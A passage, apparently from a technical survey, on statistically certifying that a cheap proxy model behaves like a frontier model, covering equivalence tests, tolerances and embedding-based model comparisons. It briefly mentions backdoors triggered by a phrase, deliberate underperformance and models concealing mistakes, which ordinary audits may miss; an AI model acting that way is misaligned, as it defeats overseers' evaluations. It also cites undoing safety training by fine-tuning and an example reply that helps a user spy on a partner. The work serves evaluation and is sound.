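For the toxicity experiments, Richter and colleagues used safety-trained versions of Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 1.1 7B. They undid the safety training by fine-tuning each model on 50,000 unsafe responses, saving ten checkpoints per model during the process. The models continued prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Perspective API, a classifier developed by Jigsaw, then estimated what share of readers would find each continuation toxic.

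With the tolerance set to zero and at most 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama-3 checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of 48 runs. More toxic checkpoints needed fewer prompts, often a few hundred. In comparisons of each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% after 4,000 prompts.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3 8B separately on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and average toxicity rose. The model trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences even became more toxic than a version they had tuned to refuse less. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance they measured after changing the original model's sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test flagged all five models in every run.

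The detection rate fell at larger tolerances, as it should. In two cases, however, the test flagged a model in 3 of 24 runs even though the model's estimated distance was within the tolerance. Chance could explain this, since a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% gives three or more alarms in 24 runs about 12% of the time. The estimated distance may also have been wrong. For heavily altered checkpoints, the estimates rose as the network received more data and had not settled when the dataset ran out.

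For translation, the researchers accepted as much change as a better prompt would cause. They set the tolerance to the distance between Llama-3's translations with and without worked examples in the prompt, then used it to compare Llama-3 with Aya-23, a family of multilingual models. They measured quality by the mean BLEU score, which is based on overlap with a reference translation.

| Comparison | Tolerance | Quality of Llama-3 | Quality of Aya-23 | Result |
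|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B and Aya-23 8B | 0.0072 | 0.168 | 0.297 | Alarm in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts |
| Llama-3 70B and Aya-23 35B | 0.0604 | 0.079 | 0.123 | No alarm in 10 runs of up to 600 prompts |

Worked examples helped the 70B model far more than the 8B model, so the same rule produced a tolerance eight times as large for the 70B model. Aya-23 35B scored 55% higher than Llama-3 70B, and the test did not flag the difference.

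Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test is unsuited to highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase activates, because ordinary prompts may never reveal them. The test also needs a usable behaviour function, which may not exist for deception or deliberate underperformance.

### Reversing the burden of proof

The auditing test assumes that the models are within the tolerance unless the scores provide evidence otherwise. This suits a monitor, which should not raise alarms without evidence. But an evaluator who wants to use a proxy should have to show that it is within the tolerance, and a test that detects no difference does not show this. The test may have used too few prompts, or the network may have learned badly.

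Drug regulators have the same problem. The manufacturer of a generic drug has to show that the drug acts like the original. If a non-significant difference were enough, the easiest way to pass would be to run a trial too small to detect one. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) traces the statistical solution to a 1959 book by Erich Lehmann and to work on equivalence by Westlake in the 1970s. Under international guidelines from 1998 and 2000, trial sponsors should set the acceptable difference, or margin, in advance, and draft European rules from 2025 keep that approach.

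The usual equivalence test is Schuirmann's two one-sided tests (TOST). One test checks whether the data rule out a proxy rate that is too high by the tolerance or more, and the other does the same for a rate that is too low. Each uses a 5% error rate, and the evaluator declares equivalence only if both succeed. The overall error rate is still 5%, because the proxy's rate can't be both too high and too low, so a false declaration requires an error in one particular test. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the tolerance.

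Suppose a behaviour occurs in 20% of the target's responses and 22% of the proxy's, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. With n independent responses from each model, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80/n + 0.22 × 0.78/n),

which is 2.58 points for n = 500 and 1.29 points for n = 2,000. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed 2 points.

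| Responses from each model | 90% interval for the difference (points) | Equivalence within 5 points | Significant difference at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −2.2 to 6.2 | Not shown | No (p = 0.44) |
| 2,000 | −0.1 to 4.1 | Shown | No (p = 0.12) |
| 5,000 | 0.7 to 3.3 | Shown | Yes (p = 0.01) |

The ordinary test finds no significant difference at 500 or 2,000 responses, although only the larger sample justifies using the proxy. At 5,000, the difference is significant, but the proxy is still acceptable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a real case in which running models inside ReAct, a common agent framework, changed their scores on safety benchmarks significantly (p = 0.017), but the change was within the 2-point tolerance.

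With 500 responses per model, even a perfect proxy would usually fail the test. Two samples of that size from the target model would show equivalence only about 26% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes around 1,100 responses per sample. If the true rates are 20% and 22%, the chance of passing is 17% with 500 responses per model and 75% with 2,000.

A successful test supports a certificate stating with 95% confidence that the two models' rates of this behaviour differ by less than 5 points on these prompts. The certificate does not cover agreement on individual prompts. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared models with their compressed versions in 1,707 public benchmark results. In 145 of these, the two versions had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of the 145 they answered different questions correctly.

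### Inconclusive results

Evaluators of language models have started to use equivalence tests, and the results are often inconclusive. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* reports an audit of whether calibration measurements are distorted by truncated log-probabilities, since APIs that return log-probabilities usually do so only for the most likely tokens. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers set a tolerance of 0.02 on expected calibration error, the average gap between the two. In four setups they hosted themselves, truncation changed this error by at most 0.00006 on multiple-choice questions, well within the tolerance.

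*What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, 2026) appears to describe an earlier stage of the same work, with 167 questions and four models. Sneiderman found that the result did not hold for free text. With 20 tokens returned per position, more than 1% of the probability was missing at about one position in five.

The audit also compared three pairs of conditions on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with a tolerance of 0.015 on the Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome). All three comparisons were inconclusive. In one, which changed the sampling temperature, the interval excluded zero, so there was evidence of a difference, but not enough to tell whether it was within the tolerance. GPQA Diamond has no more questions to add, so an evaluator who gets an inconclusive result has to find another dataset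 or do without the certificate.

Singh estimates how many questions an equivalence test on accuracy needs when the original and compressed models answer the same ones. The number depends mainly on how often the two models disagree on individual questions. For a tolerance of 2 points, he gives 749 questions for GPQA and 2,164 for MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, because the compressed models typically disagreed with the originals on 4.8% of GPQA questions and 14% of MMLU questions. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of questions needed.

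Even these numbers are too low. Singh intends them to give an 80% chance of success when the models are equally accurate, but his formula counts failures on only one side of the interval. When failures on both sides are counted, the chance is about 60%, and reaching 80% takes roughly 1,040 and 3,000 questions. A small proxy will usually disagree with a frontier model more often than a compressed model disagrees with its original, so validating it will take even more questions.

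### Who should set the tolerance

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. None came with a tolerance set in advance. Ten included no number, and the numbers in the other six were results that had already been measured.

Researchers who set a tolerance justify it in different ways. *Safety Under Scaffolding* uses 2 points, the smallest difference that its authors think could affect a deployment decision. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the gap between its groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and it also reports results at 3 and 7 points. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o mini on listeners' ratings of sound adjustments. It uses a tolerance of 0.25 on a five-point scale and defends this as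 stricter than a rule of thumb of half a standard deviation, which would be 0.44. The 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so a tolerance of 0.2 would have reversed the conclusion.

The deployment argument is the soundest of these because it starts from how someone will use the result. A large gap between groups of models is little help in deciding which differences matter within a group, and a standard deviation measures how much ratings vary, not whether listeners care. The reference changes that Richter and colleagues used have a similar weakness, as the tolerance of 0.0604 for Llama-3 70B shows.

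The people who will act on the evaluation should therefore set the tolerance, and do so before anyone compares the models, because the evaluator who saves money by using the proxy has a motive to choose a wide one. Suppose a developer will withhold a model if the behaviour occurs in more than 30% of responses. If the proxy's rate is 22% and the tolerance is 5 points, the target's rate is at most 27%, which is under the limit. If the limit were 25%, the same tolerance would be too wide, because the target's rate could exceed the limit. Comparisons need a tighter tolerance than single rates. When an evaluation tests whether one set of instructions reduces the behaviour more than another, each rate may be off by 5 points, so the difference between them may be off by 10. Rare behaviours also need a tighter tolerance, since 5 points is useless for a behaviour with a rate of 1%.

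Koobs and Koning think such choices are so hard to defend that researchers should stop testing against a fixed margin. They would instead report the smallest margin the data support, which in the worked example is 6.2 points with 500 responses and 4.1 with 2,000. Readers could then judge whether that margin is small enough for their own decisions. Critics they cite object that an identical repeat of the study would fail at the reported margin half the time, and that choosing a claim to fit the data doesn't test it. Koobs and Koning reply that a procedure should be judged by how well it supports decisions.

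*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins derived from the data as exclusion bounds, using them to rule out larger effects without declaring equivalence. This approach seems right for proxies too. Readers with other purposes can use the bound, but if it were also the criterion for passing, every proxy would pass at some margin.

### When either model changes

A certificate covers only the two versions the evaluator compared. Developers update models behind the same API name, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that most such updates go unmonitored. Its first-token test can detect one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. If the API returns log-probabilities, an evaluator could run this test daily and renew the certificate when it raises an alarm. The betting test of Richter and colleagues could monitor the behaviour itself, with fewer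 alarms about changes that don't matter. With either test, the absence of an alarm doesn't extend the certificate to later versions.

Even if the new target is shown to be close to the old one, the evaluator still has to compare the current proxy directly with the current target. If the proxy was within 4.1 points of the old target and the old target is within 2 points of the new one, the proxy could be 6.1 points from the new target, outside the tolerance of 5. If each of those two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. Over several updates, small changes that each pass can also add up to a large one, a problem that *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* mentions for its own bounds. If only the proxy has changed, the evaluator can reuse the target's stored responses and only needs to run the new proxy.

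The behaviour function has to stay fixed as well. In a small experiment with one model and one mathematics benchmark, Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from each response. Measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

Renewal may need fewer responses if the evaluator can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Checking an ordinary equivalence test repeatedly would inflate the rate of false certificates, but betting can also be used to test for equivalence and avoids this problem. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, use bets to decide whether an update has made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither, up to a tolerance. They declare the change negligible if two gamblers both win, one betting that accuracy has not risen by the tolerance or more and the other that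 it has not fallen by that much. Two further gamblers bet that it has risen or fallen, respectively, by more than the tolerance. To win, each gambler needs a wealth of 2/α, or 40 for an error rate of 5%, because whatever the truth, a wrong decision requires one of two gamblers to win a bet that should lose. A language model judges every prompt cheaply and people label only selected ones. In their experiments, this method needed fewer labels in total than the alternatives. They compare versions of one model on accuracy, but the same pairs of bets could compare a proxy with its target on any score with known limits.

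## Comparing models by embeddings of their responses

A behaviour function measures one property, so an audit of toxicity gives no information about translation. Embeddings record much more of each response, often as several hundred numbers, and evaluators can use them to compare models on free text before deciding what to score. The comparison then depends on how close together the encoder places texts, which may not match how similar a human reader finds them.

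The data kernel perspective space (DKPS) represents each model as a point, using embeddings of its responses, so that models with similar responses lie close together. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (Helm, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024) uses these points to predict properties that are hard to observe directly, such as whether a model's training data included sensitive material.

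### From responses to a map

To build a map of n models, a researcher does the following:

1. Put the same m queries to every model, r times each.
2. Convert every response to a vector with the same encoder.
3. For each model and query, average the r vectors. Model i is now a matrix X̄ᵢ with one row per query.
4. For each pair of models, compute the distance D(i, j) = ‖X̄ᵢ − X̄ⱼ‖ / √m, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
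5. Find one point zᵢ per model, in a space of few dimensions, so that the distances between points match the distances between matrices as closely as possible. One version of this step minimises the sum of (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ − D(i, j))² over all pairs.

Step 5 is called multidimensional scaling. Suppose there are two queries and the encoder returns a single number. Model A's averages are 0.2 and 0.6, model B's are 0.2 and 0.9, and model C's are 0.6 and 0.6. Before the division by √2, the distances are 0.3 between A and B, 0.4 between A and C, and 0.5 between B and C, so the three models form a right triangle on the map. Rotating, reflecting or shifting the triangle leaves these distances unchanged, so only the distances on a map have meaning.

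Helm and colleagues tried this on 550 "models" that they made by adding one sentence to the prompt of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Half the sentences were about Ronald Fisher's work in statistics and half were about his support for eugenics. Each model answered 100 questions about Fisher once, and the first dimension of the resulting map separated the two groups. The researchers then predicted how often each model would say yes to a new question, "Was RA Fisher great?", by copying the rate of its nearest neighbour on the map. The predictions improved with more models and more questions.

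### What the convergence results guarantee

A map drawn from samples is an estimate of the map that unlimited responses would give. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues, 2024) proves that the estimated distances approach the true ones as the number of repeats grows, if the responses do not vary too much. Let γ be the variance of a model's embedded response to a query, summed over the coordinates. Averaging r responses reduces the expected squared error of that query's row in the matrix to γ/r. The theorem requires the mean of γ over the queries, divided by r, to go to zero. If γ is bounded, increasing r is enough, however many queries there are. The proof covers convergence along a subsequence of repeat counts, because multidimensional scaling can have several equally good solutions.

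The 2024 theorem is weaker than it seems when the number of queries, m, also grows, because the paper divides the distance by m instead of √m. If two models' averages are 1 apart on every query, this distance is 0.1 with 100 queries and 0.01 with 10,000. If the encoder's vectors have bounded length, all models therefore converge to the same point as m grows. Dividing by √m avoids the problem, and the same condition on the variance is still sufficient.

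Evaluators also need to know how many repeats are enough. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, use the √m version and bound the error of the whole map for a finite number of responses. With high probability, the error is at most

K × (c × n/√(mr) + Γ/r),

where Γ is an upper limit on γ, and K and c depend on how the models and their responses are distributed. For a fixed set of queries, the repeats have to grow faster than the square of the number of models. Doubling the number of models while keeping n/√(mr) constant takes four times as many repeats per query, and so eight times as many responses in total.

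The bound assumes that the average responses have limited length and few extreme values, and that the true map keeps the same number of dimensions as the number of models grows. It also assumes that the models are well spread along every dimension. Acharyya and colleagues show that this last condition holds if the collection contains only a few distinct kinds of average behaviour, each with a fixed share of the models, as when developers fine-tune many variants of a few base models.

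An evaluator can't yet use the formula to choose the number of repeats, because c is unknown in practice. In a simulation with 25 models, two queries and about 1,400 repeats, the average error was 0.149 and the bound was 0.376, but the researchers had picked the constants. Their test on real text used responses from one small model, Gemma 2 2B, to two queries.

Both theorems take the encoder and the queries as given, so more repeats can't recover anything the encoder discards. Helm and colleagues add that different query sets produce maps of different quality, and they expect that no one can know in advance which set is better without some prior understanding of the models.

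### Predicting benchmark scores from cached responses

Public leaderboards store scored responses from many models. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) use these responses to estimate a new model's benchmark score from a few queries. They put the new model on a map with the old ones, fit a linear regression that predicts the old models' scores from their positions, and apply it to the new model. Nobody has to score the new model's responses, which helps when scoring requires human raters or expensive simulations.

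They tested the method on four tasks from HELM-Lite, a public benchmark suite, with 93 to 95 models per task and one response per query. They predicted each model's score using only models outside its family, so no Llama model was used to predict another Llama model's score. The table gives the mean absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1. "Sample" is the alternative of scoring the new model's answers to the same few queries. "No queries" means guessing the average score of the other models.

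| Task | No queries | Sample, 4 queries | Map, 4 queries | Sample, 16 | Map, 16 | Sample, 64 | Map, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 0.093 | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.131 | 0.177 | 0.097 | 0.087 | 0.066 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| WMT-14 (translation) | 0.049 | 0.075 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.234 | 0.167 | 0.105 | 0.079 | 0.082 | 0.039 | 0.070 |

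With four queries, the map is clearly better than scoring the sample. With 64, it is only slightly better on MedQA and translation, and much worse on MATH. A weighted average of the two estimates helps little on MATH, where its error with 64 queries is still 0.061.

Helm and colleagues report that the method can cut the number of queries more than tenfold, but this is true mainly when very few queries are used. With one LegalBench query, the map's error is 0.090. The sample's error falls with the square root of the number of queries, so it takes about 18 scored answers to match the map. But guessing the average of the other models, without querying the new one at all, is almost as accurate, with an error of 0.093. With 16 queries, when the map is much better than that guess, it reduces the number of queries needed by a factor of about 3.5.

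The choice of encoder also matters most when there are few queries. On one part of MATH, the best of six encoders had about 20% less error than the worst with a single query, but all six performed about equally well with 30 or more. For multiple-choice tasks, the researchers gave each answer option its own coordinate instead of using a text encoder, so that averaging repeated responses would give the probability of each option.

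### Why a predicted score is not a match

Helm and colleagues prove their result for a simpler method, which gives the new model its nearest neighbour's score. They assume that scores change by at most γ per unit of distance across the map (this γ is not the variance above). If the nearest neighbour appears at distance δ and every position on the map is off by at most c, the error in the predicted score is at most γ × (δ + 2c). The Wasserstein bound on score error has the same form.

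The assumption about γ can fail. Two models can give identical answers to the 16 queries used to build the map but score differently on the benchmark because they answer the other queries differently. The distance between them is then zero, so no finite γ works. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that when the map uses only some of the queries, the assumption holds only in a probabilistic sense. That is enough for predictions that are right on average over many models, but a certificate concerns one particular proxy and target, and an average error of 0.03 over 95 models doesn't limit the error for that pair.

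The target may also be unlike the models on the map. A nearest-neighbour prediction can't exceed the highest score among the cached models, so it will be too low for a frontier model that beats them all. Helm and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because most people evaluate weaker models, but it is serious for anyone evaluating a frontier model. The linear regression could in principle predict scores above the best cached one, but they leave the theory and testing of such extrapolation to future work.

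Even a perfect prediction would give only the benchmark score. The regression uses only the directions on the map that correlate with the score, so two models can be far apart on the map and have the same predicted score. The prediction could replace a proxy for an evaluator who needs only the target's MedQA score, but it wouldn't help one who wants to study the responses themselves.

The error bound for maps comes closer to a certificate. Acharyya and colleagues propose using it to test whether two models have the same true position. If every estimated position is within κ of the true one, two models whose estimated positions are more than 2κ apart must have different true positions. The true distance is also at most the estimated distance plus 2κ, which would be evidence of closeness if the evaluator could calculate κ. For a single pair, though, the distance between the two matrices is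 a better measure than the distance on the map. The usual form of multidimensional scaling works by projection, so a map with too few dimensions makes models look closer than their matrices are.

### What averaging discards

Suppose the encoder returns a single number for how strongly a response recommends a treatment, from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favour). One model always scores 0 (neutral), and the other scores −1 half the time and +1 half the time. Both average 0, so the two models share a position on the map. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving all of the probability a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. The total variation distance is also 1, because the models never give the same answer. An evaluator counting strong recommendations, for or against, would count every answer from the second model and none from the first.

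More repeats don't help, because the averages are already exact. The distance in step 4 is a form of MMD whose kernel is the dot product of two embeddings, which detects only differences between averages. The distance therefore limits the error only for scores that are weighted sums of the embedding's coordinates. A score for a rare behaviour almost never has that form. If a model conceals its mistakes in 2% of responses, this shifts its average embedding by only 2% of the distance between a typical concealing response and a typical other one. Small changes of style in the remaining 98% can easily shift it more. Helm and colleagues note that it is unclear how to interpret their theorems for properties that don't depend on the models' average responses.

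Some encoders scale every embedding to length 1, which limits the information lost by averaging. The average of different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1, and it gets shorter the more the responses vary. A model that always gives the same answer therefore can't have the same average as a model that alternates between two answers, but two models whose responses vary by the same amount in different ways still can.

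### DistDNA and the cost of few repeats

To avoid averaging, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDNA*, keep all the responses to each prompt and compare them by MMD with a Gaussian kernel,

k(z, w) = exp(−‖z − w‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how close two embeddings must be to count as similar. This kernel is characteristic, so with unlimited responses the distance is zero only if the two models' embeddings have the same distribution on every prompt. In the treatment example with σ = 1, the average similarity is 1 within the neutral model, 0.57 within the divided one and 0.61 between them. MMD² is therefore 1 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35, where the dot-product kernel gives 0.

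Hu and colleagues developed DistDNA to identify which model is behind an API. They collected reference responses from 115 checkpoints (saved versions of models), then drew new responses at 36 combinations of sampling settings and matched each new set to its nearest reference. Each set had four responses to each of 20 prompts. Matching with the Gaussian kernel identified the right checkpoint 81.3% of the time, compared with 73.7% for LLM-DNA, an earlier method that compresses the averages into 512 numbers. The paper reports this as a 10.36% gain, in relative terms.

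A version of DistDNA that used uncompressed averages reached 80.4%, so most of that gain did not come from keeping the distribution. The Gaussian kernel mattered more in hard cases. It raised accuracy from 37% to 41% on the fifth of the queries with the closest rivals, and from 58% to 92% in a test on distributions with equal averages. Averages are thus usually enough to tell checkpoints apart, because that takes only one difference. But a proxy has to be close to the frontier model in every respect that the evaluation might score, and equal averages don't show that it is.

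Sampling noise makes measured distances too large, and Hu and colleagues calculate by how much. Let V be the variance of a model's responses to a prompt in the kernel's space, averaged over the prompts, and R the number of responses per prompt. Then, on average,

measured squared distance = true squared distance + V(target)/R(target) + V(proxy)/R(proxy).

Both extra terms shrink in proportion to 1/R. If V is 0.4 for both models, the squared distance comes out 0.2 too large with four responses per prompt and 0.05 too large with 16. For two samples of the same model, the true distance is zero, so the expected squared self-distance is the sum of the extra terms. An evaluator can remove this noise on average from squared MMD, though not from total variation, by estimating V from each model's responses and subtracting V/R for each model. This gives the standard unbiased estimate of MMD².

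The correction matters when choosing between proxies. Suppose proxy A has a true squared distance of 0.10 from the target and V = 0.6, while proxy B has a distance of 0.15 and V = 0.2. With four responses per prompt, A's own noise adds 0.15 to its measured distance and B's adds 0.05. The target's noise adds the same amount to both, so B appears closer even though A is truly closer. With few responses per prompt, uncorrected distances favour proxies whose responses vary less.

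DistDNA also illustrates how little a nearest match means. In one experiment, the researchers included models that were not among the references and accepted a match only if the distance was below a threshold. A threshold that accepted about 95% of the known models also accepted 83.5% of the unknown ones. A trained filter lowered the share of unknown models accepted to 52%.

### Temperature can matter as much as the checkpoint

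Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Hu and colleagues measured its effect on 41 checkpoints by fitting a normal distribution to each checkpoint's embedded responses at each setting. When they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8, the average Wasserstein distance between a checkpoint's old and new responses was 3.05, more than the average of 2.73 between different checkpoints of the same family. Lowering it to 0.7 moved the responses by 3.72, near the average of 4.00 between checkpoints of different families.

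These distances come from only 32 samples per setting. A second measure, squared Hellinger distance, gives the same order for the first comparison (0.975 for the change to 0.8, against 0.943 within families), but its values are all so close to the maximum of 1 that the differences are hard to interpret.

A certificate therefore has to specify both models' temperatures, because a proxy that matches its target at 0.7 may not match it at 1.0. The finding also suggests an easy way to improve a proxy. An evaluator could try several temperatures for the proxy, keep the one that comes closest to the target, and validate that choice on new prompts. Using the same prompts for both steps would understate the distance.

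Hu and colleagues also found that, with 80 responses per model, they could identify models more accurately from 16 responses to each of five prompts (99.8% correct among 30 checkpoints) than from one response to each of 80 prompts (92.4%). This advice does not apply to proxies, because a certificate based on five prompts covers little of what an evaluation would test, even though five prompts can be enough to recognise a model.

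### Deciding which differences count

An embedding distance mixes differences that matter with differences that don't. One solution is to calibrate it on changes whose importance is already known. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, do this with a method they call distribution-based perturbation analysis. It works on any two sets of responses, such as those before and after a change to the prompt, or those of two models:

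1. Collect k responses from each source and embed them.
2. Compute the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two embeddings) for every pair within the first set, and for every pair with one response from each set.
3. Measure how much these two collections of similarities differ, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the effect size.
4. Run a permutation test on the effect size, as in model equality testing.

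Rauba and colleagues tested whether models react to the right things by writing prompts about patients' risk of heart disease and changing them in two ways. Control changes, such as a different name for the patient, should not affect the recommendation, while target changes, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in another risk category, should affect it. The false positive rate is the share of control changes that the test flags, and the true positive rate is the share of target changes that it flags. The best model was Phi-3 when the user would accept a false positive rate of at most 1%, and Mistral 7B when the limit was 5%.

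In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and compared several models with GPT-4. Only SmolLM and Llama-3.1 differed significantly. As they caution, a non-significant result does not mean that the full distributions are identical, so the paper's summary of its experiments goes too far in saying that most models align with GPT-4. The effect sizes are also hard to interpret on their own. Telling GPT-4 to act as a doctor gave a non-significant effect size of 0.22, while telling it to act as a comedian gave a significant one of 0.32.

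The method can also miss a large difference because it never compares the second source's responses with each other. Suppose the target's embedded answer is −1 or +1 equally often and the proxy's is always +1. The similarity between two target answers is 1 half the time and −1 half the time, and so is the similarity between a target answer and a proxy answer. The true effect size is therefore 0, even though the proxy never answers −1 and the models' average embeddings differ. MMD detects the difference because it also includes the similarity within the proxy's responses.

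The two kinds of change would still be useful for validating a proxy, with MMD as the distance. An evaluator could measure how far control changes and target changes each move the target model's responses. If the proxy is closer to the target model than most control changes are, it differs by about as much as a change the evaluator has agreed to ignore. If it is as far away as the target changes are, the evaluator should reject it. Distance is only a rough guide, however, because a small difference can still matter.

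Rephrasing a question is one source of control changes. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, and then asked about "R.A. Fisher". The model answered yes 87.0% of the time to the first version and 94.8% to the second, with 168,700 responses to each. With that much data, an ordinary test rejects equality, though hardly any user would consider the questions different. One description of the experiment also changes "great" to "a great man" in the second version, so the full stops may not explain the whole gap.

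They therefore change the null hypothesis. The user defines a set of rephrasings that should make no difference, and the null hypothesis becomes that the new question has the same response distribution as at least one of them. For yes-or-no answers, the researcher samples m rephrasings, collects r responses to each, and computes

T = smallest value of |yes rate for rephrasing j − yes rate for the new question|.

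The test rejects if T exceeds a threshold. For a fixed total of m × r responses, the researcher has to choose between more rephrasings and more repeats. Too few rephrasings may leave out the one that matches the new question. With too many, each gets few repeats, so the yes rates are noisy and one may land near the new question's rate by chance, hiding a real difference. Acharyya and colleagues use a small pilot sample to estimate the range of yes rates, then choose m, r and the threshold together. The hypothesis also applies to embedded free text, but their proofs and procedure cover only yes-or-no answers.

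To test a proxy this way, an evaluator would compare its yes rate with the target's yes rates across all the rephrasings. If the target's rates run from 87% to 95%, a proxy at 90% is within the variation caused by irrelevant changes of wording, but a proxy at 80% is outside it. To keep a proxy from passing just because there is too little data to detect a difference, the evaluator should require the confidence interval for its rate to lie inside the target's range.

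This standard is too easy to meet when the target's answers vary a lot with wording. If rephrasing moves the target's rate anywhere between 30% and 90%, almost any proxy will pass. The proxy's rates could also match the target's rates for different wordings. Suppose the target says yes to "RA Fisher" 87% of the time and to "R.A. Fisher" 95% of the time, and the proxy's rates are the other way round. Each of the proxy's rates equals one of the target's, but the models differ by 8 points on both questions. That is harmless in an evaluation that averages over many wordings, but with a single wording the proxy's result would be off by 8 points.

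## The missing distance over free-text answers

Yes rates of 87% and 95% are 8 points apart, but there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two paragraphs. Total variation requires a rule for when two outputs count as the same, MMD requires a similarity between outputs, and Wasserstein distance requires a distance between them. These choices are obvious for categories and numbers. For free text, the evaluator has to choose based on what the evaluation will score.

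### Three replies to a risky request

Suppose a user asks how to read his partner's messages without her knowing, and three models reply:

- A: "I can't help you read her messages without her permission."
- B: "Spying on a partner is something I won't assist with."
- C: "I can't help you read her messages without her permission, but try her unlocked laptop."

A and B both refuse, in different words. C copies A and adds a harmful instruction. Four measures put the replies at these distances:

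| Measure | A to B | A to C | B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Embedding distance (illustrative) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Difference in harm | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference in appeal to permission | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The word edits are exact Levenshtein distances, counted in whole words. The embedding distances are invented to follow the common pattern that texts sharing many words get similar vectors, but a real encoder could order the pairs differently. The last two rows come from simple rules that score each reply 0 or 1. One gives a 1 if the reply helps the user spy, and the other gives a 1 if it mentions permission.

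C is the closest match to A, both by word edits and by the invented embedding distances. If the target always gave reply A, a proxy that always helped the user spy would look better than one that always refused. That order is wrong for a safety evaluation, but it is right for a study of how models justify their refusals, because A and C appeal to the partner's permission and B does not.

### Testing similarity measures against experts

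*IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 automatic similarity measures against the judgement of experienced teachers. One dataset contains notes on students' mathematical reasoning in four classroom transcripts, and the other contains feedback on 18 student essays. The notes and feedback came from both teachers and language models, and averaged about 140 words per text.

People find it hard to rate the similarity of two paragraphs on a scale, so the researchers showed experts three texts about the same lesson or essay and asked which one was most different. Experts compared the underlying ideas in the mathematics notes, and what each text asked the student to change in the essay feedback. The researchers told them to ignore style, tone and length. Ten mathematics educators made 640 choices and seven English teachers made 458.

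A language model acting as a judge can pick the odd one out of three texts, as the experts did. The other measures give only a similarity for each pair, so Nam and colleagues converted these into probabilities. The probability that a text is the odd one out is the similarity between the other two, divided by the sum of all three similarities. If two texts have a similarity of 0.9 and each has a similarity of 0.3 with the third, the third is the odd one out with probability 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. The researchers then compared these probabilities with the experts' choices using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for perfect agreement and at most 1.

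| Method | Mathematics notes | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
| Topic model (LDA) | 0.639 | 0.476 |
| Topic model (BERTopic) | 0.619 | 0.495 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4.1) | 0.541 | 0.374 |

The topic models describe each text by its mixture of topics, which helps little when all three texts discuss the same lesson. The judge came closest to the experts on both datasets. The paper reports that it beat the other methods by 11% on the mathematics notes and 18% on the feedback. On the mathematics notes, the judge agreed with the experts on about 71% of the triplets they found easy and 44% of those they found hard, though the paper's appendix gives 73% and 35%. Guessing would give 33%. Nam and colleagues conclude that a judge can help decide which texts people should read first but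 can't replace expert review. The judge was GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, so a newer one may do better.

The conversion to probabilities puts embeddings at a disadvantage. Texts on the same topic often have high cosine similarities to one another. If the similarity is 0.9 for the two texts that belong together and 0.8 for the other pairs, the embedding correctly separates the odd one out, but the formula gives that text a probability of only 0.36. An encoder that did this on every mathematics triplet would score 0.632, hardly better than a uniform guess.

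For the essay feedback, one form of post-processing narrowed the judge's lead by bringing the best encoder to 0.415. That is 0.041 behind the judge, whose own score has a standard error of 0.029. The judge's score was also sensitive to its settings, worsening to 0.444 at a higher temperature and to 0.455, about the same as simple word overlap, when the prompt included more background. For the mathematics notes, the judge's settings made almost no difference. The post-processing that the researchers tried there left all 16 encoders between 0.665 and 0.699. Picking one text at random with full confidence would score 0.667, so these encoders seem to have captured almost nothing of what the experts were looking for.

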